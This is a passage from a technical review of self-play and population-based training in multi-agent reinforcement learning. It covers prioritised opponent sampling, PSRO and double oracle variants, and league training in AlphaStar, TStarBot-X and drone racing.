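*Diversity is Strength* (2023) adapts the rule to simulated football. The learner plays a fixed share of its games against its current policy, and the rule selects opponents for the rest. It counts a draw as half a win, raises the loss rate to a power and applies a softmax, so a checkpoint's selection probability is proportional to $e$ raised to the result. The table compares the rules for three checkpoints that the learner beats 90%, 50% and 20% of the time, with a power of 2 and no draws.

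| Learner's win rate | Uniform | $(1-p)^2$ | $p(1-p)$ | Softmax of $(1-p)^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 33% | 1% | 18% | 24% |
| 50% | 33% | 28% | 50% | 31% |
| 20% | 33% | 71% | 32% | 45% |

The weight $(1-p)^2$ suits a learner that is already strong and needs to remove its remaining weaknesses. It works badly when some opponents are far too strong, because it gives the most weight to opponents the learner never beats, which it learns almost nothing from playing. The weight $p(1-p)$ is safer for a weak learner because it is proportional to the learning signal in the Elo model. But it gives no games to an opponent the learner never beats, so a serious weakness can persist.

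Both weights nearly exclude easy opponents. With $(1-p)^2$, a checkpoint that the learner beats 99% of the time has a weight of 0.0001. It is then chosen so rarely that its recorded win rate may stay at 99% long after the learner has forgotten how to beat it. The trainer can prevent this by choosing some opponents uniformly or by retesting the whole pool at intervals. The softmax rule also keeps easy opponents in the selection, because no opponent is more than 2.7 times as likely to be chosen as another.

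In *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Gavin and Bronz (2026) compared prioritised sampling with training against only the latest opponent. Three simulated drones tried to catch a fourth in a net within ten seconds. With prioritised sampling, half the training games were against the latest opponent and half were against past opponents chosen with weight $(1-p)^2$, where $p$ was a performance score instead of the win rate. The score included how quickly the pursuers caught the evader. It also counted an evader that crashed as an easy opponent, so the pursuers trained less against evaders that couldn't fly well.

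The pursuers trained with prioritised sampling caught the evader trained the same way in 88% of games, compared with 23% for pursuers trained only against the latest opponent. The first group had an advantage because they had trained against earlier versions of that evader. But they also did better against an evader trained by the other method (93% versus 51%) and against one that followed fixed rules (88% versus 69%). Gavin and Bronz ran 10,000 test games for each pairing, so the catch rates are precise, but these games don't measure how much the results would vary between training runs.

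### Gates for new checkpoints

Some trainers test a new policy before they use it as an opponent. In AlphaGo Zero, a newly trained network had to win more than 55% of 400 games against the best network so far. Until one did, the old network kept generating all the training games, which protected the data from a bad update. A network of equal strength would pass by luck only about 2% of the time, but one with a true win rate of 55% would fail about half the time, so the test delays the use of small improvements.

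AlphaZero removed the gate and always generated games with the latest network. This avoids playing test games and uses every improvement immediately, but a bad update also affects the next training games. AlphaZero beat the version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days, which suggests a gate isn't essential in Go, although the two programs differed in other ways.

AlphaGo Zero tested each candidate network only against the current best one, which would not have prevented a cycle. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, each new best response would win every game against the current strategy and pass the test. Gavin and Bronz use a stricter test that saves a policy only when its performance against the whole opposing pool exceeds a threshold. This can detect a loss to an old opponent, but it may reject every candidate in a strongly cyclic game.

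Hernandez and colleagues ran into this problem with PSRO, which adds a policy to the population once it beats a mixture of the existing members often enough. Their first policy played almost at random, which is close to equilibrium in repeated rock-paper-scissors, so it was very hard to beat consistently. The population never grew beyond that first policy when they required an 85% win rate over 30 games. With a 60% requirement, it grew to 332 policies and training took more than two days, mostly because the program had to keep recalculating the equilibrium.

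### Setting up the pool

A trainer who uses past opponents has to decide what share of games to play against them. The examples range from 20% for OpenAI Five to nearly all games for Bansal and colleagues. A larger share protects better against forgetting but yields less training data, because a game between two copies of the current policy provides useful data from both sides and a game against a frozen checkpoint provides it from only one. A 20% share therefore means 10% less data per game on average, and a 50% share means 25% less. If the share is too small, new checkpoints start losing to old ones, and if it is too large, they beat the old ones but improve slowly against each other.

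The saving interval should be short compared with any strategy cycle. If play cycles every 1,000 updates and the trainer saves a checkpoint every 1,000, the pool will fill with copies of the same strategy. A very short interval wastes space on near-duplicates, and uniform sampling then picks too many opponents from periods when the policy hardly changed. Near-duplicates appear in the results table as neighbouring rows that are almost identical, while sudden jumps between rows suggest that the interval is too long.

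A larger pool can hold more strategies, but it makes win rates harder to track. Even 100 games per opponent give only rough estimates, and at that rate a pool of 1,000 needs 100,000 games per round. Heinrich and Silver compare a small pool that constantly replaces its members to a running average that gives too much weight to recent policies. In their poker tests, which used exact calculations, exploitability stopped improving earlier when recent policies counted for more. A trainer can detect a pool that is too small by saving some of the dropped checkpoints and testing the learner against them later. If the learner starts losing to them, the pool needs more room or a better rule for what to keep.

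The simplest rule is to drop the oldest checkpoint, which works well when early versions are too weak for the current policy to learn from. Another is to drop the checkpoint with the lowest rating. *AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) uses this rule for the main pool of its poker program, where a new policy replaces the lowest-rated member if it has a higher rating. This keeps the opponents strong, but a low-rated checkpoint may be the only one that exploits a particular weakness. Before dropping it, the trainer should check whether it still beats the current policy and whether another member plays the same way.

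Murgoci and colleagues also keep a separate buffer of older and often weaker checkpoints so that the program learns to exploit mistakes as well as avoid them. In Leduc poker, the program won about twice as much from weak opponents as a version trained only on the main pool. The buffer may not be the reason, since the program also trained against hand-written weak players and could remember previous hands. Its winnings fell by about half when the researchers hid those hands from it.

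## Growing a population by best responses

A pool of past checkpoints contains whatever strategies the learner happened to pass through. A trainer can also build the pool deliberately, by finding the strongest mixture of the policies collected so far and then training a new policy to beat it. *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary* (McMahan, Gordon and Blum, 2003) called this method double oracle, where an oracle is any procedure that returns a best response, and used it to plan a robot's path past hidden sensors. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) extended it to games too large for exact calculation and named the result policy-space response oracles (PSRO).

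### The procedure

Both methods repeat four steps.

1. Play the policies in the population against one another and enter their average scores in the meta-game table.
2. Solve the table for a mixture of policies for each player. Double oracle uses a Nash equilibrium of the table, while PSRO allows other rules, known as meta-solvers.
3. Find a best response to the opponent's mixture, searching the whole game and not just the population. Double oracle calculates this response exactly, and PSRO trains it by reinforcement learning.
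4. Add the response to the population and return to step 1.

The trainer stops when no response beats the mixture, and keeps the mixture instead of the newest policy. To play the mixture, a player draws one policy from it before each game and uses that policy until the game ends.

Here is the procedure on rock-paper-scissors, starting with only "always rock".

| Round | Population | Equilibrium of the table | Exploitability | Best response |
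|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rock | always rock | 1 | paper |
| 2 | rock, paper | always paper | 1 | scissors |
| 3 | rock, paper, scissors | ⅓ each | 0 | none scores above 0 |

Plain self-play goes through the same three policies and then returns to rock. Double oracle instead responds to the mixture of all three, finds no policy that beats that mixture, and stops.

Double oracle saves time when most policies never matter. In the robot problem, for example, a path with a loop is never worth considering. On a map of 135 by 113 cells with 92 possible sensor placements, McMahan and colleagues used double oracle to find the equilibrium in 30 rounds and 18 seconds. Solving the whole game directly took 8,713 seconds, partly because the computer ran short of memory. On a smaller map with 32 placements, double oracle took 1.9 seconds and the direct method took 57.

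### Choosing the mixture

PSRO reduces to plain self-play if the meta-solver puts all the weight on the newest policy, and to fictitious play if it gives every past policy equal weight. In *NeuPL*, Liu, Marris and colleagues (2022) draw such rules as interaction graphs, in which an arrow from one policy to another shows the share of the first policy's training games played against the second. Plain self-play is a chain, and in fictitious play each policy has equally weighted arrows to all its predecessors.

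In the earlier example, A beats B by 0.6, B beats C by 0.6 and C beats A by 0.2. If the policies joined the population in the order A, B, C, the next policy would train against the following mixtures.

| Meta-solver | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest only | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Uniform | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Nash | 3/7 | 1/7 | 3/7 |
| α-Rank | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

α-Rank imagines a group of players who keep switching to a policy that beats their current one, and weights each policy by how much of the time the group spends on it. Here each policy loses to exactly one other, so the group divides its time equally. In its strictest form α-Rank ignores the size of a win. *A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning* (2019) proposes it for games with more than two players or without zero-sum scores, where PSRO's guarantees for Nash equilibria no longer hold. *Multi-Agent Training beyond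 Zero-Sum with Correlated Equilibrium Meta-Solvers* (2021) instead uses correlated equilibria for such games. In a correlated equilibrium, a shared random signal recommends a policy to each player, and no player gains by ignoring it.

Balduzzi and colleagues proposed a rule called rectified Nash, which trains each policy in the equilibrium only against those it already beats or draws with. This is meant to build on each policy's strengths and so keep the population varied. But McAleer, Fox and colleagues (2020), in *Pipeline PSRO*, found a small game where it fails. They added a fourth move to rock-paper-scissors that scores 0.4 against each of the other three, so always playing that move is the equilibrium. Starting from rock, rectified Nash soon has rock, paper and scissors in its population. Rock then trains against an equal mixture of rock and scissors, and the best response is rock itself,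 which scores 0.5, so the learner never picks the fourth move. The same happens to paper and scissors, and training ends with an exploitability of 0.4. The ordinary Nash rule trains against a mixture of all three moves, and only the fourth move scores above zero against that mixture.

The Nash rule also has a weakness, because the learner never practises against policies with zero probability. Lanctot and colleagues therefore tried meta-solvers that give every policy some minimum weight. In Leduc poker, spreading 40% of the weight evenly over the population gave the lowest exploitability, but spreading 10% worked best against fixed, weaker players.

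### Stopping a response and filling the table

When best responses are computed exactly, a response that fails to beat the mixture proves that the mixture is an equilibrium, but a learned response may fail only because its training did. In *Anytime PSRO for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, McAleer, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained each response in Leduc poker for a fixed 100,000 games, while Pipeline PSRO trains each response until its score stops rising. Liu and colleagues object that a trainer cannot tell a temporary plateau from a true best response. Stopping too early fills the population with weak policies, but any training after a response has stopped improving is wasted.

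A response that only draws against the current mixture may still be worth adding to the population. The Pipeline PSRO paper proves that, in a symmetric game, if the population lacks some policies used in an equilibrium of the full game, at least one of the missing policies doesn't lose to the current mixture. The best response to that mixture, though, may not belong to any equilibrium.

Filling the table also takes a lot of computation. McAleer and colleagues played 3,000 games for each entry in Leduc poker. With 50 policies per player, that comes to 7.5 million games, and a third player would multiply the number of entries by 50. The Anytime PSRO experiments did not count these games as part of PSRO's training, so they understate the computation it needs. *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) reports that filling the table takes more computation than any other part of the method, and proposes a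 way to avoid playing these games.

Playing too few games can change the mixture completely. If noise made C's narrow win over A look like a narrow loss, A would appear to beat both other policies and the equilibrium would put all its weight on A. Playing extra games between closely matched policies is therefore better than playing every pair equally often.

Other recent variants change how the trainer obtains responses. *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) aims to learn them from fewer games, and *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026) has a language model write each policy as a readable program.

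### What the convergence proof guarantees

Double oracle with exact responses always reaches an equilibrium in a finite game. The mixtures are an equilibrium of the table, so no policy already in the population can gain against them. If both players' best responses are already in the population, neither player can gain by switching to any policy, so the mixtures are an equilibrium of the full game. Otherwise at least one player adds a new deterministic policy, which can happen only finitely many times. The scores of the two best responses also give the exploitability at each round, or a lower bound on it if the responses are learned.

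Exploitability can rise before it reaches zero. The Anytime PSRO paper has an example that amounts to three policies, X, Y and Z, where Y beats X by 1, Z beats Y by 2, and X and Z draw. Starting from X, the exploitability is 1. Double oracle then adds Y and puts all the weight on it because it beats X, which raises exploitability to 2 because Z beats Y by 2. Exploitability falls to 0 only when Z is added. In a larger version with nine actions, exploitability rose in every round except the last. This matters in practice because training usually runs out of computing time long before the procedure finishes.

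Double oracle can also take a very large number of rounds. *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2024) proves this with a game in which both players secretly choose a number. The player with the higher number scores 1, or 2 if it is exactly one higher. The only equilibrium is for both players to choose the highest number allowed. Suppose both start with 0. The best response is 1, because it scores 2 while any larger number scores only 1. The best response to 1 is 2, and so on through every number, with exploitability staying at 2 until the end. If the players enter their numbers as 20 binary digits, the game needs only a few dozen states to describe, but double oracle needs over a million rounds.

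Tie-breaking cannot avoid this, because each round has only one best response. For games in which both players see the full state, Zhang and Sandholm's comparable result requires the procedure to break ties in the worst possible way. They also note that runs on very large games usually need only tens or hundreds of rounds to reach strong play. Imperfect responses may sometimes help. In the number game, a learner that accepted any winning number would skip most of the numbers in between.

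A better meta-solver doesn't remove the problem if it uses only the table. In *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove that for every such meta-solver and any number of policies, there is a game in which PSRO either misses the equilibrium or adds every policy before reaching it. This can happen even when the equilibrium uses a single policy that a meta-solver with information from outside the table would find within three rounds.

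### Training responses in parallel

PSRO trains one response at a time, often from scratch, so each new response has to relearn the game's basic skills. Lanctot and colleagues built a parallel version, Deep Cognitive Hierarchies, with a fixed number of levels that all train at once, each against a mixture of the levels below. They tested it on a two-player laser-tag game. When independent learners met opponents from a different training run, the players' combined reward fell by 34% on one map and 72% on another. With a ten-level Deep Cognitive Hierarchy, the drops were 5.5% and 15%. Training against a population can therefore reduce overfitting to particular opponents, even when the goal isn't to find an equilibrium.

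But the lower levels never stop changing, which keeps disturbing the levels above them. Pipeline PSRO fixes this by freezing policies one at a time. The lowest active learner trains only against a mixture of frozen policies. Each learner above it trains against the frozen policies and the active ones below it. When the lowest learner stops improving, the trainer freezes it, the next one up takes its place, and a new learner joins at the top. Every policy therefore finishes its training against a fixed mixture, as in ordinary PSRO, but it enters that final stage with skills it has already learned.

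With three learners in Leduc poker, Pipeline PSRO reached an exploitability of 0.4 almost twice as fast as a version in which all three trained separately against the same mixture. Deep Cognitive Hierarchies and rectified Nash never reached a low exploitability. In Barrage Stratego, which gives each player eight pieces, Pipeline PSRO won 71% of its games against four earlier programs, but those programs could not beat even intermediate human players.

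### Mixing at every decision

Drawing one whole policy at the start is an inefficient way to mix in a game with many decisions. *XDO* (McAleer, Wang and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which player 1 chooses one of two games of rock-paper-scissors that both players then play. A deterministic policy for player 2 specifies a move for each game, so player 2 has nine such policies. An equal mixture of "rock in both", "paper in both" and "scissors in both" is an equilibrium policy for player 2, yet PSRO added all nine policies in 122 of 150 runs. With ten games to choose from, there would be 59,049 policies.

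Extensive-form double oracle, or XDO, combines policies at each decision instead. It builds a smaller version of the game, in which each decision allows only the actions that some policy in the population would choose there. It solves this smaller game, finds best responses to the solution in the full game and adds their actions to the smaller one. Three policies that cover rock, paper and scissors in both games are then enough to allow every combination. Each round except the last adds at least one action, so the number of rounds grows at most in proportion to the number of situations the players can distinguish.

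In Leduc poker, XDO needed less than a twentieth as many rounds as PSRO to reach an exploitability of 0.05, which is the two best responses' combined score of 0.1 averaged over the two seats. PSRO was still more exploitable after 150 rounds than XDO was after seven. The same weakness may explain why, in earlier work by Lanctot and colleagues, PSRO improved faster than Neural Fictitious Self-Play at first but finished with higher exploitability. They suggest that Neural Fictitious Self-Play's average network mixed actions more accurately at decisions late in the game.

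Counting rounds understates the computation XDO needs, because each round solves a game that may be almost as large as the original. *Regret-Minimizing Double Oracle for Extensive-Form Games* (2023) points out that XDO keeps halving the error it allows in these solutions, and each halving roughly quadruples the number of steps. In the worst case, the total work is still exponential. The paper proposes looking for new responses at regular intervals instead of waiting for an accurate solution. This version was much less exploitable than XDO in a sequential form of Blotto after the same amount of computation.

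### Preventing exploitability from rising

Anytime PSRO lets the opponent use any policy in the game, whereas the ordinary method assumes that the opponent will use only policies from the table. The trainer then chooses the mixture of one player's population that loses least against this unrestricted opponent. In round 2 of rock-paper-scissors, this mixture is one third rock and two thirds paper, which has an exploitability of ⅓ instead of 1. In the game with X, Y and Z, exploitability goes from 1 to ⅔ to 0. Exploitability can never rise as the population grows, because every earlier mixture is still available.

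In a large game, the trainer can't consider every opponent, so one opponent keeps learning while the mixture keeps adjusting to it. That opponent then joins the other player's population. With neural networks, exploitability could still rise, but it rarely did in the experiments. In a game where players choose continuous movements on a hilly surface, PSRO became more exploitable than an untrained policy and took about five million games to recover. Anytime PSRO remained less exploitable than the untrained policy throughout.

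The method can get stuck if the learner keeps returning policies already in the population. Against a mixture of one third rock and two thirds paper, paper and scissors are both best responses, each scoring ⅓. If the learner returns paper, the population doesn't grow and the mixture stays the same. The proof therefore requires the learner to return a new best response whenever one exists, which is difficult to guarantee with reinforcement learning.

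### Does diversity lower exploitability?

Many PSRO variants reward a new policy for being different as well as for winning. They often measure difference by scores, so a policy counts as new if no mixture of existing policies produces the same results against the opponents in the table. Yao, Liu and colleagues prove in *Policy Space Diversity for Non-Transitive Games* (2023) that a wider range of scores is neither necessary nor sufficient for a better population. They judge a population by its population exploitability, the lowest exploitability that any mixture of its policies can achieve.

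Rock-paper-scissors shows how the score measure of diversity can favor the wrong strategy. Suppose a player has rock and paper, and the only opponent in the table plays rock. Scissors would score −1, a score that neither rock nor paper gets, and adding it would reduce the exploitability of the player's best mixture from ⅓ to 0. If the game also had a "resign" move that always lost two points, its score of −2 would be even further from the existing scores, so the measure would rank it above scissors, although it is useless.

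Yao and colleagues instead measure how far a policy's behaviour is from the nearest mixture of existing policies. They define behaviour as the probability that the policy's own choices lead to each decision and action. Adding a policy that is new by this measure always enlarges the set of mixtures the population can form, so the population exploitability cannot rise. They report that their method produced policies that were significantly less exploitable than those from earlier PSRO variants in several games.

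This guarantee is weak, however, because adding any policy never raises population exploitability. Resigning also differs from every mixture of rock and paper, so it would earn a diversity reward under this measure too. Only the other part of the objective, the score against the current mixture, steers the learner away from resigning. Diversity lowers exploitability when the new behaviour defends against an attack that works on every existing mixture, and neither measure tests for that directly.

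Global PSRO trains several candidate responses, estimates how exploitable the population would be after adding each one, and keeps the candidate with the lowest estimate. Zhang and colleagues report lower exploitability than earlier versions of PSRO for the same number of training games. The estimates depend on training opponents to find the best attacks on the population, so if those opponents miss an attack, the method can still choose the wrong candidate.

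### One network for the whole population

NeuPL, short for neural population learning, stores all the policies in a single network. Besides the usual observations, the network receives the mixture of opponents that a policy should beat, and this input determines which policy it plays. All the policies train at the same time and share what they learn about the game. Two policies with the same target mixture are identical, so the population grows only when the meta-solver produces a new target. Policies can also train against each other in a circle, which is impossible when each new policy trains only against older, frozen ones.

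Liu and colleagues tested NeuPL on a version of rock-paper-scissors in which players move around a grid, collect items and try to work out what the opponent is carrying. They compared populations of eight policies by letting each side choose its best mixture. NeuPL's population beat those from PSRO even when PSRO had used twice as many training updates. Another test suggests that NeuPL benefited from reusing what its network had already learned. A new learner with random weights could beat a mixture of the first two NeuPL policies but failed against mixtures of the first four or seven, while learners that started with parts of the trained NeuPL network succeeded. In simulated two-against-two football, the interaction graph stayed close to a chain, so training closely resembled plain self-play.

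Unlike frozen policies, policies that share a network can overwrite one another's skills. The comparison was between populations, so it doesn't show how easily an opponent trained specifically to beat NeuPL's policies could exploit them. Beating other versions of PSRO also doesn't show that a population is better than a single policy trained with a well-tuned policy-gradient method.

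## Training a league of agents together

PSRO freezes each policy after training it, then trains a new one to beat the frozen population. A trainer can instead let several agents learn at once and play one another. Researchers call these agents a population, but they also use the word for a method of tuning training settings. The two are easy to confuse because some well-known programs use both.

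### Two meanings of "population"

Population-based training, which DeepMind researchers introduced in 2017, carries out many training runs in parallel. From time to time, it compares two runs, copies the better run's network weights and hyperparameters to the worse run, and randomly changes some of the copied hyperparameters. Hyperparameters are settings, such as the learning rate, that the learning algorithm does not adjust itself. The runs do not need to play each other, so the method also works for tasks with no opponent.

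The agents in a league play each other, and frozen copies of old policies stay available as opponents. Each agent's role determines which opponents it plays. Copying weights between agents can harm a league, because it replaces one opponent with a near-duplicate of another.

### Capture the Flag

In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) used a population in both senses. They trained 30 agents to play Capture the Flag in a modified version of the video game Quake III Arena. Two teams of two try to carry each other's flag back to their own base, and the team with more captures after five minutes wins. Each game uses a randomly chosen map, and the agents see only the pixels on their screen and their game points.

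For each training game, the program picked one agent at random and then three others, favouring those of similar strength. If the first agent beats another with probability $p$, the other agent's weight in the draw is proportional to $e^{-18(p - 1/2)^2}$. An agent that the first one beats 83% of the time gets about 14% of the weight of an equally strong agent. The program then split the four into teams at random, so agents had to cooperate with changing partners as well as face changing opponents. It drew only on the 30 current agents and kept no old checkpoints as opponents.

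A game lasts 4,500 actions, and a plain self-play agent rewarded only for the final result learned nothing. The game also reports 13 kinds of event, such as picking up a flag or getting tagged by an opponent, which sends a player back to base. Each agent had its own table of rewards for these events. The researchers decided which events were good or bad, and the sizes of the rewards started at random and evolved through population-based training.

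1. The program periodically compares two agents, using Elo ratings to estimate how often two copies of one would beat two copies of the other.
2. If the stronger agent would win more than 70% of the time, the weaker one copies its weights, reward table and hyperparameters.
3. Each copied reward or hyperparameter has a 5% chance of moving up or down by 20%.
4. The agent then trains for 1,000 games before its settings can change again.

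As the paper words the rule, an agent copies another whenever its own chance of winning is below 70%. Two equal agents would then copy each other, so the threshold presumably refers to the stronger agent's chance of winning. Reinforcement learning maximises each agent's internal rewards, while the copying favours rewards that lead to wins.

To see what each part contributed, Jaderberg and colleagues tested navigation and teamwork by having pairs of identical agents fetch flags on unfamiliar maps without opponents.

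| Training method | Flags per game |
|---|---|
| Plain self-play with the game's standard points as rewards | 9 |
| Population with the standard points | 14 |
| Population with evolved rewards | 23 |
| The same, with a network that also tracks slower changes | 37 |

The improvement from 9 to 14 could come from varied partners and opponents or from better hyperparameters, because the researchers introduced both at once.

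In a tournament with 40 experienced human players, pairs of agents captured an average of 16 more flags per game than pairs of humans. The agents reacted faster (in 258 milliseconds, against 559 for the humans) and hit with more of their shots (80% against 48%). With their accuracy reduced to the human level, the agents won less often than before, but still more often than the humans.

Two professional game testers then looked for weaknesses in a fixed pair of agents. When every game used the same map, they were winning consistently after six hours. They had drawn the agents' preferred routes and coordinated their attacks to avoid those routes. When the map changed every game, they won only 25% of games even after twelve hours. Training in a population had therefore left the agents with predictable habits that were harder to exploit on random maps. Jaderberg and colleagues also acknowledge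 that such a population is difficult to keep diverse.

### AlphaStar's three roles

AlphaStar's league keeps old policies and has agents with different roles. In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time, and they see only the parts of the map near their own units. Each player chooses one of three races, Terran, Protoss or Zerg, which have different units and buildings. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* describes a league with twelve learning agents. Each race had one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters. The trainer regularly froze copies of these agents and added them to the league as permanent opponents.

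| | Main agent | Main exploiter | League exploiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Job** | Beat everyone | Beat the current main agents | Beat the whole league |
| **Opponents** | 35% current main agents, 50% all frozen players, 15% forgotten players and old main exploiters | Main agents, current or past | All frozen players |
| **When a copy joins the league** | Every 2 billion steps | On beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | On beating every frozen player in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps |
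| **Reset afterwards** | Never | Always | 25% of the time |

A reset returns an exploiter to a network that has only learned to imitate human players. An exploiter needs only one attack that works against its targets, even if other opponents could easily defeat it. Once a copy of the exploiter joins the league, the main agents can learn to stop that attack. Resetting the exploiter then makes it more likely to find a different attack than if it kept refining the old one.

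The forgotten players in the table are past main agents that the current main agent can no longer beat. If there are none, and no old main exploiter is still a threat, that 15% of games goes to self-play. A main exploiter that wins less than 20% of its games also practises against earlier main agents near its own level.

Prioritised sampling favours opponents that still beat the learner, so the learner trains more often against a new attack that works. Suppose a main agent beats each of 899 frozen players 90% of the time but beats a new exploiter only 20% of the time. With uniform sampling, it would meet the exploiter about once in 900 games. If each opponent is weighted by $(1-p)^2$, where $p$ is the main agent's win rate against that opponent, it would meet the exploiter about once in 15 games.

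### What human data contributed

Random exploration is unlikely to discover a new strategy in StarCraft. An agent that fights well with ground units will lose more games when it first tries aircraft, because it doesn't yet know how to use them. DeepMind addressed this by using human games in three ways. Every agent started as a network trained to imitate 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%. A penalty kept the agent's choices close to the original network's throughout training. DeepMind also sometimes rewarded the main agents for following a strategy from a randomly chosen human game, including the order of its first 20 buildings and units.

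DeepMind measured these contributions in shorter experiments with one map, Protoss against Protoss, and 10 billion training steps, roughly a twentieth of the full run. On a scale where a program that never acts scores 0, an agent trained without human data had an Elo rating of 149, compared with 418 for the game's own "very easy" program. An agent trained only by imitation reached 936, and reinforcement learning from that starting point added only 84 points, for a rating of 1,020. Adding the penalty raised the rating to 1,400, and adding the human strategies raised it to 1,540.

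### What the league contributed

The exploiters made less difference than the human data. Adding main exploiters raised the main agent's rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. The 284-point gain corresponds to an expected win rate of 67% or 76% for the stronger agent against the weaker one, depending on which of the paper's two approximate formulas one uses.

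Even this gain may be partly due to the choice of test opponents. Of the 57 agents DeepMind used to calculate the ratings, 20 were league exploiters from the full training run, and a main agent that had trained with league exploiters would have had more practice against such opponents. The larger leagues may also have used more computation, if the 10-billion-step limit applied to each agent separately.

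Another experiment left out the exploiters and varied only the main agent's opponents. The last column gives the main agent's lowest win rate against any past version of itself, averaged over training.

| Opponents | Elo | Lowest win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Past versions, chosen uniformly | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, prioritised | 1,273 | 70% |
| Current version only | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half current version, half prioritised past versions | 1,540 | 71% |

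Plain self-play was only 21 Elo points behind the best mixture, but it left the agent losing to some of its own past versions. Playing only past versions prevented most of this forgetting but made the agent much weaker. A trainer looking only at Elo would see almost no reason to keep old opponents.

After 44 days of training, AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active human players with each race on Battle.net, the game's official online service. The imitation network alone had ranked above 84% of them. AlphaStar played under anonymous accounts, so these games don't show how well people could have exploited it after studying its play.

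*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* also reports three-way cycles among the frozen players, counting only wins in at least 70% of games. About 3 million cycles included at least one exploiter, and about 200 contained only main agents. There are fewer ways to choose three main agents, but that doesn't explain the whole difference. Even if only a tenth of the players were main agents, about one trio in a thousand would contain only main agents, so about 3,000 such cycles would be expected if cycles were equally common in all trios. The main agents therefore improved in a fairly orderly way, and most of the cyclic strategies came from the exploiters.

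The main exploiters became weaker relative to the league as training went on. DeepMind took this as a sign that the main agents were becoming more robust. It also found that the main agents did better against separately trained agents that followed 17 chosen strategies. But an exploiter has a fixed number of steps to catch up with a main agent that has trained for weeks, so it may run out of time before it can exploit a weakness that exists.

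### TStarBot-X, a cheaper league

That problem is worse on a smaller budget. In *TStarBot-X*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020) at the technology company Tencent built a league that generated training data at about 1/73 of AlphaStar's speed. They trained only Zerg agents on a single map. Their first attempt copied AlphaStar's design, with one main agent, two main exploiters and two league exploiters. In several repetitions, the main agent settled on one of two early attacks within a few days, and the whole league used few types of unit.

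With AlphaStar's step limits, a single exploiter period would have taken more than ten days. With shorter periods, exploiters that restarted from the imitation network could hardly catch up with the main agent. Han and colleagues made four changes.

- **Different starting points.** Some exploiters started from one of six networks, each trained further on human games with a particular unit or strategy.
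- **Fewer resets.** Exploiters could continue from an earlier exploiter that won between 20% and 50% of its games against the main agent. They returned to their starting network only if there was no suitable predecessor.
- **Hand-written rules.** Six rules encouraged the main agent to make sensible responses, such as preparing a defence after seeing enemy aircraft.
- **A moving reference.** A penalty kept each agent close to its own policy from about 12 hours earlier, much as R-NaD keeps a policy close to a reference that it updates. Staying close to the imitation network had held the main agent back because that network was weak.

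The researchers compared these changes in week-long runs with the same total computing power. The new exploiters made the main agent clearly stronger than it was in the copy of AlphaStar's league, but the league as a whole improved only slightly. One likely reason is that each exploiter had 8 graphics processors (GPUs) instead of 16. The rules helped a little more, and the moving reference helped much more.

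After a longer training run of up to 57 days, TStarBot-X beat two players at Master rank 11–0 and 13–0, and two at the higher Grandmaster rank 7–0 and 4–1. The two Masters specialised in other races but had to play Zerg, and the program could see more than the final AlphaStar because it had no camera limit. The Grandmaster who won a game noted that the program was poor at handling several tasks at once.

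Han and colleagues also checked AlphaStar's Zerg games against humans and found that the agent built its army from the same four unit types in every Zerg-against-Zerg game. Using much more computation therefore did not ensure variety, at least in that match-up. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* suggests another cause of narrow play. Allowing agents to act faster than the usual limit lowered their Elo rating by more than 100 points, possibly because they spent more effort on controlling units precisely than on finding new strategies.

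### A league for racing drones

A league can be much simpler if only one agent needs to learn. Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small drone to race against up to three others through a series of gates. The learner's opponents were past versions of itself 75% of the time. The researchers saved a checkpoint every 100 training iterations and drew newer ones more often. By the end, there were about 55 checkpoints, and the newest half accounted for about three quarters of these draws from past versions.

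The other 25% of the time, opponents came from a pool of 20 fixed policies. Four had trained alone for the fastest lap and ignored other drones. The other 16 were checkpoints from a group of four agents that had learned together. There were no exploiters. The fixed policies gave the learner experience with reckless opponents and unfamiliar racing lines, which it might never have encountered by racing only its own past versions. Variety serves a different purpose here than in StarCraft, because a collision can put both drones out of the race.

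Geles and colleagues compared training methods in 64,000 simulated races with four drones each. Policies trained alone had the fastest average lap, 4.93 seconds, but crashed in most races. Policies trained only against past versions of themselves averaged 5.06 seconds per lap and had a completion rate of about 80%. The league policy had the highest completion rate and an average lap of 4.96 seconds. The comparison somewhat favours the league policy, because its rivals in these races included the same kinds of policy as the fixed pool it trained against.

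In races between four identical copies of a drone policy, league training made no clear difference. The league policy and the policy trained only against its own past versions both completed about 90% of the race. The league policy did better than the other when more drones raced, though its completion rate fell to 56% with eight. Most of the safety benefit over solo training therefore came from training against opponents of any kind, while the fixed pool of opponents helped in unfamiliar or crowded races.

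In real flight, the league policy raced Marvin Schaepper, a five-time Swiss champion, at speeds of up to 22 metres per second. Both finished every solo run, and the policy's best time over three laps was 16.07 seconds, compared with 17.11 for Schaepper. In five one-on-one races, the policy always finished, while Schaepper covered 53% of the distance on average before crashing. In four races with three autonomous drones, the policy covered 92% of the distance on average and Schaepper covered 58%.

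These are only nine races against one person. The autonomous drones also received every drone's position and speed from a motion-capture system, whereas Schaepper flew by video from his own drone. Only the league policy was tested in real flights, so the evidence that it was safer than policies trained in other ways comes from simulation.

### Setting up a league

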